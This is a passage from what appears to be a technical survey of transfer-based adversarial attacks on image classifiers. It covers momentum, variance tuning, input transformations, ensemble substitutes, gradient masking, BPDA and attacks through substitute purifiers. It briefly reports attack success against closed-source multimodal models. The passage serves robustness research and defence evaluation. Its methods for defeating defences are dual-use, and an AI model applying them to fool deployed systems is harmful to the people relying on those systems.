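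Momentum does not entirely prevent overfitting to the substitute. Yin and colleagues ran attacks of up to 20 steps on Inception-v3 and found that transfer to Inception-v4 fell with more steps for the plain attack, the momentum attack and their own attack. Theirs uses Adam, a training method that accumulates squared gradients as well as gradients, so that pixels with small gradients still move. At ten steps, the plain attack succeeded 27.5% of the time, the momentum attack 54.3% and the Adam attack 60.7%. Starting the plain attack from a random point, as PGD does, lowered its rate to 18.9%.

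### Gradients from nearby points and altered pictures

Variance tuning corrects the gradient with others taken close by. The attacker draws random points x′ around the current picture and computes

V(x) = average of ∇ₓL(θ, x′, y) − ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

The momentum rule then uses ∇ₓL + V in place of ∇ₓL. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, describe V as coming from the previous step. Wang and colleagues define it at the current point, so the gradient there cancels out and only the average over its neighbours remains. In both versions, a slope that exists only at a single point has little effect on the update.

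Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks on VGG-16 with 1 to 20 steps. The plain attack transferred worse as steps increased, while variance tuning kept improving. Variance tuning takes much more computation, because their version computes 20 extra gradients at every step.

Another group of attacks alters the picture before computing the gradient:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, T(xₜ), y)) )

For input diversity, T is the random resizing described earlier, with padding to restore a fixed size. Other attacks average the gradient over copies with different brightness scales, mix in a little of a picture from another class, or shuffle and rotate blocks of the image. A perturbation that works only when it lines up exactly with the substitute's filters loses its effect under these changes, so the attack favours patterns that survive them. The translation-invariant method has a similar effect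 for shifted copies, but it blurs the gradient instead of computing one for each copy, which saves time.

Li, Guo and colleagues intervene inside the substitute. If h(x) is the output of a middle layer for the clean picture and h(x + δ) is its output for the altered one, they pass on

h(x) + (1/γ) · ( h(x + δ) − h(x) )

to the layers above. With γ = 10, those layers receive only a tenth of the change. The substitute's answer stays closer to the correct label, as the target's probably does, and the gradients of the two models stay better aligned, especially after the first 20 steps.

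One paper compared attacks on ImageNet, running each for 100 steps on a ResNet-50 substitute with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The plain iterative attack fooled 13 target models 22.4% of the time on average. Momentum raised this to 28.6%, random resizing to 46.9%, and the paper's own method to 57.1%.

### Nearby weights and several substitutes

An attacker can vary the substitute as well as the picture. Large geometric vicinity (LGV) continues training the substitute at a high learning rate, which keeps its parameters moving, and saves copies θ₁, θ₂, … along the way. The attack then uses the copies one after another in random order:

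xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θₖ₍ₜ₎, xₜ, y)) )

where k(t) is the copy used at step t. A peak that appears on only one copy will not attract the attack for long. Collecting the copies costs far less than training several networks from scratch.

An ensemble attack uses networks that really are different. Dong and colleagues average the class scores of K substitutes before turning them into probabilities:

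s(x) = w₁s₁(x) + … + w_K s_K(x), with weights that add up to 1

One way to attack several substitute models together is to average their scores and attack the loss of the combined model. This worked better than averaging their probabilities, as Liu and colleagues had done, or averaging their losses. With Inception-v3 as the target and momentum in the attack, the success rate was 87.9% for averaged scores, 83.3% for averaged probabilities and 81.9% for averaged losses.

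The same experiment gives the best evidence that iterative attacks overfit. Dong and colleagues held out each of four models in turn and made adversarial examples on the other three, averaging those models' scores.

| Target left out | FGSM | Plain iterative | Iterative with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception-v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
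| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

With three substitutes, the plain iterative attack transferred better than FGSM to every target. The budget and number of steps were unchanged, so the additional substitutes must account for the reversal. Larger perturbations cannot explain it, because FGSM still moves every pixel by the maximum amount.

### When more steps help

Studies that vary the number of steps T differ in how they set the step size α. If α = ε/T, more steps divide the same total distance into smaller moves. If α stays fixed, more steps make a longer path, which can push more pixels to the edge of the budget ε and keep adjusting the rest.

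Xie, Wang and colleagues kept the step size α fixed in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021). Their attack on Inception-v3 combined momentum, random resizing and gradient blurring. Going from 10 to 50 steps raised its success against three undefended targets by 6.9 points, averaged over ten step sizes. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that the effect of extra steps in targeted attacks on ensembles depends on the step size. With a budget of 20, the best step size was about 15. Many steps did worse than few at a step size of 5, but better at large step sizes. The paper suggests that small steps settle into a solution specific to the substitutes, while large ones keep the search moving.

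Targeted attacks generally need more steps, but more steps alone are not enough. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), the plain attack's targeted success rate from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 never exceeded 0.2% in tests of 10 to 400 steps. An attack that also mixes in other images and searches for regions where the loss stays high throughout rose from 0.6% at 10 steps to 14.6% at 100 and 17.1% at 400.

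Adding steps also eventually stops helping against current commercial systems. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests a targeted attack on six models that take images and text, including GPT-5.4. Average success rose from 69.5% with 100 steps to 85.5% with 300, then was 82.5% with 400 and 84.5% with 500. Each model was tested on only 100 image pairs, so the changes after 300 steps look more like a plateau than a decline.

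The effect of more attack steps also depends on the substitute. *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2021) trains a substitute specifically to produce transferable examples, and more steps clearly raised attack success on CIFAR-10. In speaker recognition, *AS2T* (2022) found that more steps usually helped, but not for some pairs of models, especially those with different designs.

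Most of these results can be explained if extra steps fit the perturbation more closely to whatever gradients the attacker supplies. If all the gradients come from one fixed network, much of the extra fit is to that network's quirks. Using gradients from several networks, nearby points or altered images shifts more of the fit to what models share. A fixed step size also helps by using more of the perturbation budget.

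In a competing account, the early steps matter most. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) assumes that perturbation directions found near the clean image transfer better than those found farther away, which agrees with the gradient measurements on VGG-19. If this were the main problem, taking the largest steps first should largely solve it. Zhang and colleagues tried four such schedules on the plain attack, and the best raised average success at ten steps only from 36.1% to 38.4%. With its best settings and equal steps, the attack reached 51.6%.

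### Small steps for defended targets

Xie and colleagues tried step sizes from 1.6 to 16 with a perturbation budget of 16, and found that large steps worked better against undefended models and small steps worked better against defended ones. They suggest that an undefended target's loss surface resembles the substitute's closely enough for even a coarse search to find a shared peak, while a defended target's surface differs more and requires a finer search. This is plausible, but they varied only the attack and did not measure how similar the surfaces were.

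With small steps, the attack overfit the substitute again. Against defended targets, the original attack's success rate first rose and then fell as the number of steps increased. Xie and colleagues countered this by randomly blanking some pixels before computing each gradient. With that change, the success rate was 15.5 points higher after 200 steps than after 10.

The defended models in this comparison had trained on adversarial examples from other, fixed networks. Xie and colleagues also attacked three more robust models, and no attack fooled them more than 12.6% of the time, even with four substitutes. The advice on step size may therefore not apply to robust targets.

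### The current ranking of attacks

Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark runs these attacks under the same settings: a ResNet-50 substitute, a budget of 16/255 and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps. Their published averages include the substitute, which inflates the averages of iterative attacks. Excluding it lowers FGSM's average from 30.3% to 28.7% and the plain iterative attack's from 27.7% to 21.7%. The next table averages their results over the seven other undefended models, three convolutional networks and four transformers.

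| Attack | Main change | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | None (plain iterative attack) | 19.6% |
| FGSM | Single step | 28.5% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 34.3% |
| DIM | Momentum and random resizing | 50.9% |
| VMI-FGSM | Momentum and variance tuning | 54.6% |
| ILPD | Weakened change in a middle layer | 69.7% |
| MEF | Search for flat regions of high loss | 86.7% |
| DRA | Fine-tuned substitute | 88.2% |
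| OPS | Many transformations and random perturbations | 96.5% |

OPS fooled the transformer ViT 90.6% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the plain attack. The weak transfer from a convolutional network to a transformer seen in the earlier comparisons is therefore no longer a serious obstacle at this budget when the target is undefended. Gains against the benchmark's adversarially trained model were much smaller.

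When the substitute is an ensemble of four convolutional networks, the transformers are the only targets outside the ensemble. Averaging the networks with equal weights fooled the transformers 54.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that methods that adjust the weights or gradients do better, but four such methods scored 54.2%, 54.1%, 55.3% and 39.7%, which hardly supports this. A method that samples many versions of the substitute's weights reached 71.0%. LGV reached 44.6%, about twice the 22.8% that the momentum attack reached with ResNet-50 alone. LGV fooled Inception-v3 less often than the four-network ensemble did (80.6% against 99.5%), which suggests that it did not use Inception-v3 as a substitute and that the comparison with the ensemble is uneven.

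Targeted attacks, which the benchmark runs for 300 steps, show a similar mismatch. L2T, an untargeted method that learns which transformations to combine at each step, beat the best transformation attack designed for targeting on all seven undefended targets, averaging 77.6% against 54.0%. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that transformation attacks designed for targeting generally outperform the others.

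Wang and colleagues also criticize how researchers compare attacks. Several newer gradient methods do no better than variance tuning, and AI-FGTM, which is based on Adam, does worse than plain momentum. Some researchers compared their own transformation attacks with gradient methods, which are usually weaker, instead of with other transformation attacks. Many recent methods compute many gradients per step, so Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report how much computation each attack uses. They also recommend saving each adversarial example as an ordinary image file before testing it, because some studies use fractional pixel values, which such a file cannot store.

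Using the standard ten steps may also distort rankings of attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the best settings raised the success rate of variance tuning by 4.3 points but that of momentum by only 1.1. Against Google's vision service, five attacks with default settings succeeded 23.6% of the time on average, and adjusting the settings alone added 11.6 points.

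## Defences that hide gradients, and purifiers that share weaknesses

The attacks in the previous section all follow gradients, so gradient masking can stop them when they are run directly on the defended model. Masking makes the gradients useless to an attacker but does not correct the model's errors, so adversarial examples made on an ordinary substitute may still work. Transfer is therefore a simple test of whether a defence has made a model robust or only hard to attack directly.

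### A misleading loss curve

Suppose an attacker can change a picture only by adjusting one number, u, between −8 and 8. An undefended classifier computes the score s = 3 − 0.5u and gives the right label when s is positive. The loss rises steadily with u, so a single gradient step takes the attacker to u = 8, where the score is −1 and the label is wrong.

A defence now adds a small ripple to the score:

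s = 3 − 0.5u + 0.4 sin(2u)

At u = 8 the score is −1.1, so the defended model still misclassifies the picture. The label switches slightly sooner, at about u = 5.3 instead of 6. But at u = 0 the ripple reverses the slope, and the loss falls as u increases. A single-step attack therefore moves to u = −8, where the score is 7.1 and the picture is harder to misclassify than before. An iterative attack with steps of 1 moves to u = −1, where the slope sends it back to 0, and it alternates between these two points forever. An attacker who computes the attack on the undefended classifier instead moves to u = 8 and fools both models.

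The curve can also be flat. If the computed loss is exactly zero for every u between −3 and 3, the gradient at the picture is zero and the attack does not move. Following the undefended classifier's gradient again leads the attack to u = 8. Papernot and colleagues mention an extreme case, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a picture the label of the most similar training picture. It has no useful gradient because small changes to the picture usually leave its output exactly the same. Attackers had nevertheless already fooled one with examples made on a smoothed version of it.

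*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) generalises this, stating that transfer can defeat any defence that disrupts the search for adversarial examples without correcting the model's wrong answers. The attack still needs a substitute that gives wrong answers on the same inputs.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known flat curve comes from defensive distillation. A classifier normally turns its class scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, and distillation adds a temperature T:

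pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

The defender trains one network at a high temperature T, trains a second at the same temperature using the first network's probabilities as labels, and then deploys the second network at T = 1. Suppose that at T = 100 the second network learns to score the correct class 500 points above the next one. During training, the next class then has a probability of under 1%. At T = 1 its probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. The factor p − y in the gradient is then zero for every class, so the attacker can't use the gradient to decide how to change the input.

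*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) recounts that distillation cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. The rate returned to almost 100% when attackers computed the gradient from the scores z instead of the probabilities. The paper's own attack, which uses only the target's labels, also broke the defence.

Papernot and colleagues reached the same result through transfer. They distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100, and FGSM applied directly to the networks largely failed against all three. They then trained an ordinary substitute on each network's labels, and FGSM examples from the substitute succeeded at every temperature. The substitute had learned where the labels switch, but its loss was not flat. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) attributes the original defence's failure to gradient masking, proposes a revised version, and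 tests it with examples from both undefended and defended substitutes.

### Single-step adversarial training

Distillation flattens the loss, while single-step adversarial training tends to make it jagged. This training aims for a low loss on single-step adversarial examples. A network can achieve that by becoming robust, or by bending its loss around each image so that a single step no longer finds a point where the loss is high. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* shows that both are solutions to the same training problem, and that large networks can end up with the second.

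On an ordinary Inception-v3, a single-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found, but on Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained version it reached only 7%. The gradient's average length rose from 0.10 to 0.17 with adversarial training, but the gradient became a poor guide to where the loss was high.

The table gives error rates on ImageNet for single-step attacks towards the least likely class, with a perturbation budget of 16/256. In the last column, the attacker uses half the budget for a random step before computing the gradient.

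| Target | No attack | White-box | Transferred from Inception-v4 | White-box after a random step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% |

The white-box attack did more damage than the transferred attack to the ordinary networks, as expected, but the reverse was true for the adversarially trained networks. The white-box attack lowered the adversarially trained Inception-v3's accuracy by 4.6 points, and the transferred attack lowered it by 14.3. The training still helped a little against transferred examples, which hurt the ordinary Inception-v3 more.

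The rippled curve illustrates why the random step works. A random move from u = 0 to u = 4 gets away from the misleading slope, and the gradient there leads on to u = 8. A random move to −4 leads back to 0, so the method sometimes fails. On the defended Inception-v3, the random step caused more errors than a two-step iterative attack (58.3%), so a random direction was a better first move than the gradient at the original picture.

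Single-step examples made on the defended networks were also weaker against other models. Inception-v4 had an error rate of 39.2% on examples from the ordinary Inception-v3 and 31.1% on examples from the defended version. The defended network had thus learned to make attacks generated from it weak, as well as to resist attacks. The paper's remedy is to train on examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the new network cannot change.

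Papernot and colleagues had found a similar pattern on MNIST. They trained a network on FGSM examples, then attacked it with FGSM, both directly and through a substitute. Perturbation budgets are given as fractions of the brightness range.

| Training budget | Attack budget | White-box error | Transferred error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
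| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

They concluded that training on small changes masks gradients, while training on large ones stops the transfer attack. The first conclusion is well supported. They tested the second only with a single-step attack from one kind of substitute, and the network in the last two rows might have done much worse against an iterative attack.

### Defences that obstruct gradients by design

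In these cases the masking was a side effect of training. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design makes gradients unusable. They examined nine papers from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obstructed gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The table shows one example of each kind of obstruction, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

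| Problem with the gradient | Defence | Attackers' remedy | Accuracy under earlier attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Approximate the gradient | 80% | 30% |
| Random | Random resizing and padding | Average the gradient over many random draws | 32.8% | 0% |
| Vanishing or exploding | PixelDefend | Approximate the gradient | 46% | 9% |

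Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the value usually leaves the row the same, so the gradient disappears. PixelDefend is an early purifier, which means it cleans a picture before classification. It uses a generative model to search for a more probable picture close to the original, and this computation is so long that gradients vanish or explode during backpropagation.

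The remedy in the first and last rows is called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). Many defended models have the form f(g(x)), where g is a cleaning step that changes the picture only slightly. The attacker runs the real g on the way forward but treats it as doing nothing on the way back:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, computed at the point g(x)

To get gradients through a step like thermometer encoding, the attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors tend to average out over many attack iterations.

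Using the approximation on both the forward and backward passes amounts to crafting the example on a substitute model. Athalye and colleagues report that this did not work at all against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding than using the approximation on the backward pass alone. A transfer attack can therefore miss a weakness that a better white-box attack finds.

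Thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack but only 67% under examples transferred from an adversarially trained model. The lower figure should have warned them that their white-box attack was failing. But even 67% greatly overstated the defence's robustness, since BPDA brought accuracy down to 30%, below the 47% that ordinary PGD-based adversarial training kept without the encoding.

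### Transfer as a test of a defence

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of obstructed gradients:

- Single-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the model beat white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no limit on the change still fail on some pictures.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

A properly working attack cannot produce any of these signs, so any one of them shows that the evaluation is flawed. But a defence that shows none of them may still be masking its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the absence of these signs as proof that gradients are not masked. They argue that when a defence injects random noise into the network, obstructed gradients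 often account for most of its apparent robustness.

For transfer attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute that is as similar as possible to the defended model and trained on the same data. If a defence adds layers to a standard network, the standard network is a good substitute. They also recommend trying a strong adversarially trained substitute and attacking several substitutes at once. The adversarial examples should fool the substitute with high confidence instead of barely crossing its decision boundary.

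They also want evaluators to compare attacks picture by picture, because a white-box attack can be flawed even if it succeeds more often than a transfer attack. Suppose the white-box attack fools a model on 60 of 100 pictures and the transfer attack fools it on 50. If the white-box attack failed on 20 of those 50, the model is vulnerable on at least 80 pictures, and the white-box attack needs improving.

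Gradient-free attacks are a useful second check, since a flat or jagged loss does not affect decision-based attacks. However, randomized models tend to defeat gradient-free attacks. Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a useless defence could pass every item.

### Target Training

Target Training is a defence whose apparent strength depends on which results are compared. *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (Lindqvist, 2020) gives the classifier two output classes for every real one and trains it on each picture twice, once under each label. A picture of a cat then gets a probability of about 0.5 for "cat" and 0.5 for a decoy class, "cat 2". An untargeted attack that searches for the smallest change that produces another label finds "cat 2" almost immediately and stops. The defence adds the two probabilities together and still classifies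 the picture as "cat".

Lindqvist tested the defence on CIFAR-10 against several attacks, including one by Carlini and Wagner (CW), which searches for the smallest change that makes a wrong class win by a chosen margin. The transferred examples came from an undefended classifier with 84.3% accuracy on clean pictures. Against PGD and CW with a large margin, which do not look for the smallest change, the defence also trains on adversarial examples from the expected attack.

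| Attack | Undefended, white-box accuracy | Target Training, white-box accuracy | Target Training, accuracy under transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW (ℓ2), no margin | 8.8% | 85.6% | 69.9% |
| CW (ℓ∞), no margin | 42.0% | 84.2% | 76.6% |
| DeepFool | 9.2% | 86.6% | 74.8% |
| CW (ℓ2), margin of 40 | 8.5% | at least 72.1% | 34.7% |
| PGD | 32.7% | at least 72.1% | 36.8% |

Lindqvist concludes that the defence stops transfer in the first three rows but not in the last two. However, the first three attacks produce examples just past the substitute's decision boundary, and such examples transfer poorly even between undefended models. It is hard to credit the defence with those results without a second undefended classifier for comparison. In the last row, examples made on the undefended classifier damage the defended one almost as much.

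Lindqvist also argues that the defence does not mask gradients, partly because it withstands a query-based attack called ZOO. But ZOO is a version of CW, so the same decoys work against it. The results in the table suggest that the defence does mask gradients, since every transferred attack did more damage than its white-box counterpart. Giving white-box CW a hundred times more steps even raised accuracy from 85.6% to 86.2%. An attacker who knew about the decoys could raise the loss on the sum of the two probabilities, or aim at a different real class. Lindqvist's evaluation does not include the first attack, and its threat model excludes the second.

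### LINAC and its secret key

Transfer is the main test available for some defences, because the attacker cannot run the defended model. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) propose one such defence, LINAC, in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*. For each image, LINAC trains a small network to predict a pixel's colour from its position. It then discards the predicted colours and passes the network's middle-layer activations at every position to the classifier. A secret 64-bit key sets the small network's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the pixels.

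The attacker may know everything except the key. Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 random keys, and the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures averaged about 30% and never exceeded 57%, compared with 93.08% for the right key. Guessing a key therefore does not give the attacker a usable copy. Rusu and colleagues then tested transfer attacks, using four attack methods and 23 substitutes. A picture counted as correct only if the classifier got it right under all four methods. For the fifth row, the classifier had to get it right under all four methods from every substitute.

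| Substitutes | Accuracy, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One undefended network | 81.91% | 86.06% |
| Ten LINAC networks with other keys | 75.64% | 83.48% |
| One network with ℓ∞ adversarial training | 54.97% | 79.42% |
| One network with ℓ2 adversarial training | 39.20% | 71.92% |
| All 23 substitutes | 37.04% | 68.41% |
| Trained bypass (not a transfer test) | 35.32% | 61.23% |

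The 23 substitutes also include ten that rebuild an approximate picture from the small network, which makes BPDA possible. Those ten alone brought ℓ∞ accuracy down to 51.17%. The ℓ2 adversarially trained network alone brought it down to 39.20%, and adding the other 22 substitutes removed only about two more points. An evaluator who used only the undefended network, usually the obvious first choice, would have estimated LINAC's accuracy at more than twice the combined figure. The combined figure is an upper limit on LINAC's robustness. It doesn't predict how well one attacker would do, because matching it would take many attempts per picture.

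The last row of the table uses the classifier's known parameters. Rusu and colleagues froze the classifier and trained a new front end for it, without the key, until the combination classified ordinary pictures with 95.35% accuracy. PGD reduced this bypass model's accuracy to 0%, so the classifier has no robustness of its own, and any protection from LINAC comes from the secret transformation. The same method reduced an earlier key-based defence, which shuffles pixels within blocks, to 0% under both norms. That defence had kept 69% accuracy under ℓ2 transfer attacks, so a transfer test can also make a model with no robustness appear robust. Rusu and colleagues claim only that LINAC hinders attacks, not that it is robust.

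### Attacking through a substitute purifier

Modern purifiers are harder to classify as masking because they both obstruct gradients and remove much of an ordinary perturbation. JPEG compression has no gradient, and computing gradients through a diffusion model takes too much memory. A diffusion purifier adds noise to the picture and then uses a generative model to remove it, in the hope that the adversarial change disappears too.

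In July 2026, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reported tests of eight purifiers on ImageNet images: two blurring filters (one of which adds noise first), JPEG compression, and five diffusion purifiers. Each purifier processed images before they reached the same ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers first ran plain PGD on the ResNet-50 alone, with a budget of 4/255, and passed the resulting images through the purifiers.

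They then included a substitute purifier in the attack. It was DDIM, a fast diffusion method, with only three noise-removal steps, so they could compute gradients through the purifier and the classifier together. Because the purifier is random, they averaged each gradient over five runs. The attack took 40 steps and about 2.3 minutes per picture, and never queried the target. For comparison, they repeated it with each of the two filters as the substitute.

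| Target purifier | Plain PGD | Through DDIM | Through mean filter | Through Gaussian filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87.6% | 51.4% | 72.4% |
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 94.2% | 100% (white-box) | 99.8% |
| Gaussian filter | 32.8% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% (white-box) |
| JPEG | 19.4% | 82.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 80.8% | 44.4% | 54.8% |
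| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| DCDefense | 6.0% | 69.6% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% | 13.2% | 16.2% |

The paper gives average success rates of 25.7% for plain PGD and 80.4% for the attack through DDIM, but both averages include the undefended classifier in the first row. Over the eight purifiers alone, the rates are about 16.5% and 79.5%, a wider gap than in the published averages.

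Some of the plain PGD successes may also be errors that the attack didn't cause. The paper says it counts only images that every system classified correctly when clean, but the same results list clean accuracies of 87.0% to 97.8% for the purified systems. Such errors could add at most 13 percentage points to any rate, which would matter for plain PGD but not for the main finding.

Distortion is also an unlikely explanation, because a change of 4/255 is small. A targeted attack through DDIM with a budget of 16/255 produced the chosen wrong label 80.9% of the time on average across the eight purifiers, compared with 2.4% for plain PGD. Generic damage to the image would rarely produce one particular label. An untargeted attack with a budget of only 8/255 succeeded at least 97% of the time against every purifier.

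BPDA had broken PixelDefend but was much less effective against DiffPure. With the same DDIM substitute, it succeeded 15.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the attack that used DDIM's real gradient. The researchers point out that diffusion purifiers visibly alter even clean images, so calculating gradients as if the purifier left the image unchanged is a poor approximation.

The choice of substitute mattered just as much. Attacks made through either of the two filters worked very well against the other, but succeeded only 7% to 16% of the time against four of the five diffusion purifiers. Against the fifth, MimicDiffusion, the success rates were 44% and 55%. The researchers' explanation is that a weak purifier leaves many parts of the picture open to manipulation, so an attack through it uses parts that a stronger purifier cleans. An attack through a strong purifier can use only what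 survives strong cleaning, and much of that survives other purifiers too.

To support this, they mapped where each purifier's output still reacts to random changes in the input. Each location gets +1 if the output stays sensitive, 0 if it hardly moves, and −1 if it always moves the same way. All pairs of maps had a positive cosine similarity. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two maps look similar if the same label is frequent in both, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Two unrelated maps that each had 70% of locations at −1, 20% at 0 and 10% at +1 would have an expected cosine of 0.45. The differences in success between substitutes support the explanation better than the maps do.

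### The classifier that every system shared

All the purified systems in this experiment use the same ResNet-50, and the attacker has its parameters, so only the purifier is unknown. The 80% figure therefore measures transfer between purifiers, not between complete systems. The attack would be harder if the attacker also had to guess the classifier.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* defends its use of a shared classifier as a way to isolate the purifier's effect. It argues that a shared classifier does not make transfer inevitable, because the attacks through weak filters used the same ResNet-50 and still failed against most diffusion purifiers. This is a good reason to think the classifier alone did not produce the result, but it does not show that the result would hold without a shared classifier. The paper's tests of unpurified classifiers give reason to doubt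 that it would, since plain PGD examples from ResNet-50 at 4/255 fooled three other ordinary designs only 2.8% of the time on average. Perturbations that survive a purifier might transfer better between classifiers than plain ones do, but testing this would require changing the purifier and the classifier together.

The finding applies most directly to an owner who downloads a public classifier and relies on a private purifier to protect it. An attacker can download the same classifier, put a public diffusion purifier in front of it, and expect most adversarial examples crafted on that combination to fool the owner's system.

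## How well examples transfer to robust models

Adversarial training, unlike a purifier, changes the classifier itself and moves its decision boundary farther from most pictures. Four studies since late 2024 have measured how often adversarial examples still transfer to classifiers trained this way. Their results range from 0.4% to 87% of pictures, largely because they used different budgets, substitutes and ways of counting.

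### Nine attacks on 181 models

Fenaux and colleagues collected 190 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and dropped nine that did not run with every attack. They used 18 of the rest as substitutes and the other 163 as targets. Of the targets, 83 were defended models from RobustBench. They also used RobustBench's perturbation budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

Using every defended model as a substitute would have taken too much computation, so the researchers ranked them by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, and picked the least robust, the median and the most robust for each dataset. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, averaged over nine attacks and all targets of each kind.

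| Substitute | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.43 | 2.54 | 33.21 | 1.70 |
| Defended, least robust | 14.72 | 7.15 | 5.36 | 3.41 |
| Defended, median | 20.85 | 9.00 | 8.16 | 4.22 |
| Defended, most robust | 22.23 | 8.27 | 7.75 | 4.38 |

Examples made on undefended substitutes lowered the accuracy of defended CIFAR-10 models by only 2.54 points, about 1/28 of the drop for undefended models. Using a defended substitute instead made the drop for defended targets 2.8 to 3.5 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 to 2.6 times as large on ImageNet, but it removed most of the drop for undefended targets. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing whether the target has a defence, and Fenaux and colleagues went on to model this as a game between attacker and defender.

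The averages include attacks that barely work, but an attacker would choose the best one. The best attack from undefended substitutes on defended CIFAR-10 models was OPS, which lowered their accuracy by 4.61 points. The best from defended substitutes was VNI-FGSM, a variance-tuning attack with momentum, which lowered it by 17.19 points, 3.7 times as much. On ImageNet, the largest drop was 3.67 points from undefended substitutes and 8.15 from defended ones, 2.2 times as much.

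The ratios are larger for VNI-FGSM alone. Its damage rose from 3.40 to 17.19 points on CIFAR-10, a factor of 5.1, and from 1.67 to 8.07 on ImageNet, a factor of 4.8. The paper's text gives "roughly 4×" and 3.86×, which are the increases divided by the starting values, so 5.1 and 4.8 are the figures to compare with another study's ratios.

Most earlier benchmarks used only undefended substitutes, so they underestimated what an attacker can do to a robust model. They may also have ranked the attacks wrongly. OPS led the 2026 benchmark by a wide margin, but with the median defended substitute on CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of defended targets by only 10.12 points. AutoAttack, which was not designed for transfer, lowered it by 12.77 points.

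### Does the substitute's own robustness matter?

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a defended substitute's robustness makes little difference to how well its examples transfer. They ranked the 68 defended CIFAR-10 models that they had not already used as substitutes, divided the ranking into ten equal groups and drew one model at random from each. They used each of these ten models to attack all the other defended models. For each of nine attacks, they computed the correlation between the substitutes' accuracy under white-box AutoAttack and the transfer success of their examples. All the correlations lay between −0.5 and 0.5.

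Ten models are too few to support the conclusion. At that sample size, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The models also differed in design and training method, which adds noise.

A correlation measures only a straight-line trend, and the main results hint that examples transfer best from substitutes of intermediate robustness. On CIFAR-10, VNI-FGSM lowered the accuracy of defended targets by 10.33 points with the least robust substitute, 17.19 with the median one and 15.56 with the most robust. PGN, a related attack, shows the same rise and fall (10.61, 16.02 and 13.55). With only one model at each level, this pattern may reflect the particular models rather than their robustness.

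The better-supported finding is that, with any of the stronger attacks, examples made on each of the three defended substitutes did more damage to defended targets than examples made on undefended substitutes. The experiment compares published defences, so it does not cover substitutes deliberately made only slightly robust, whose examples transfer unusually well.

### ImageNet defences at a budget of 4/255

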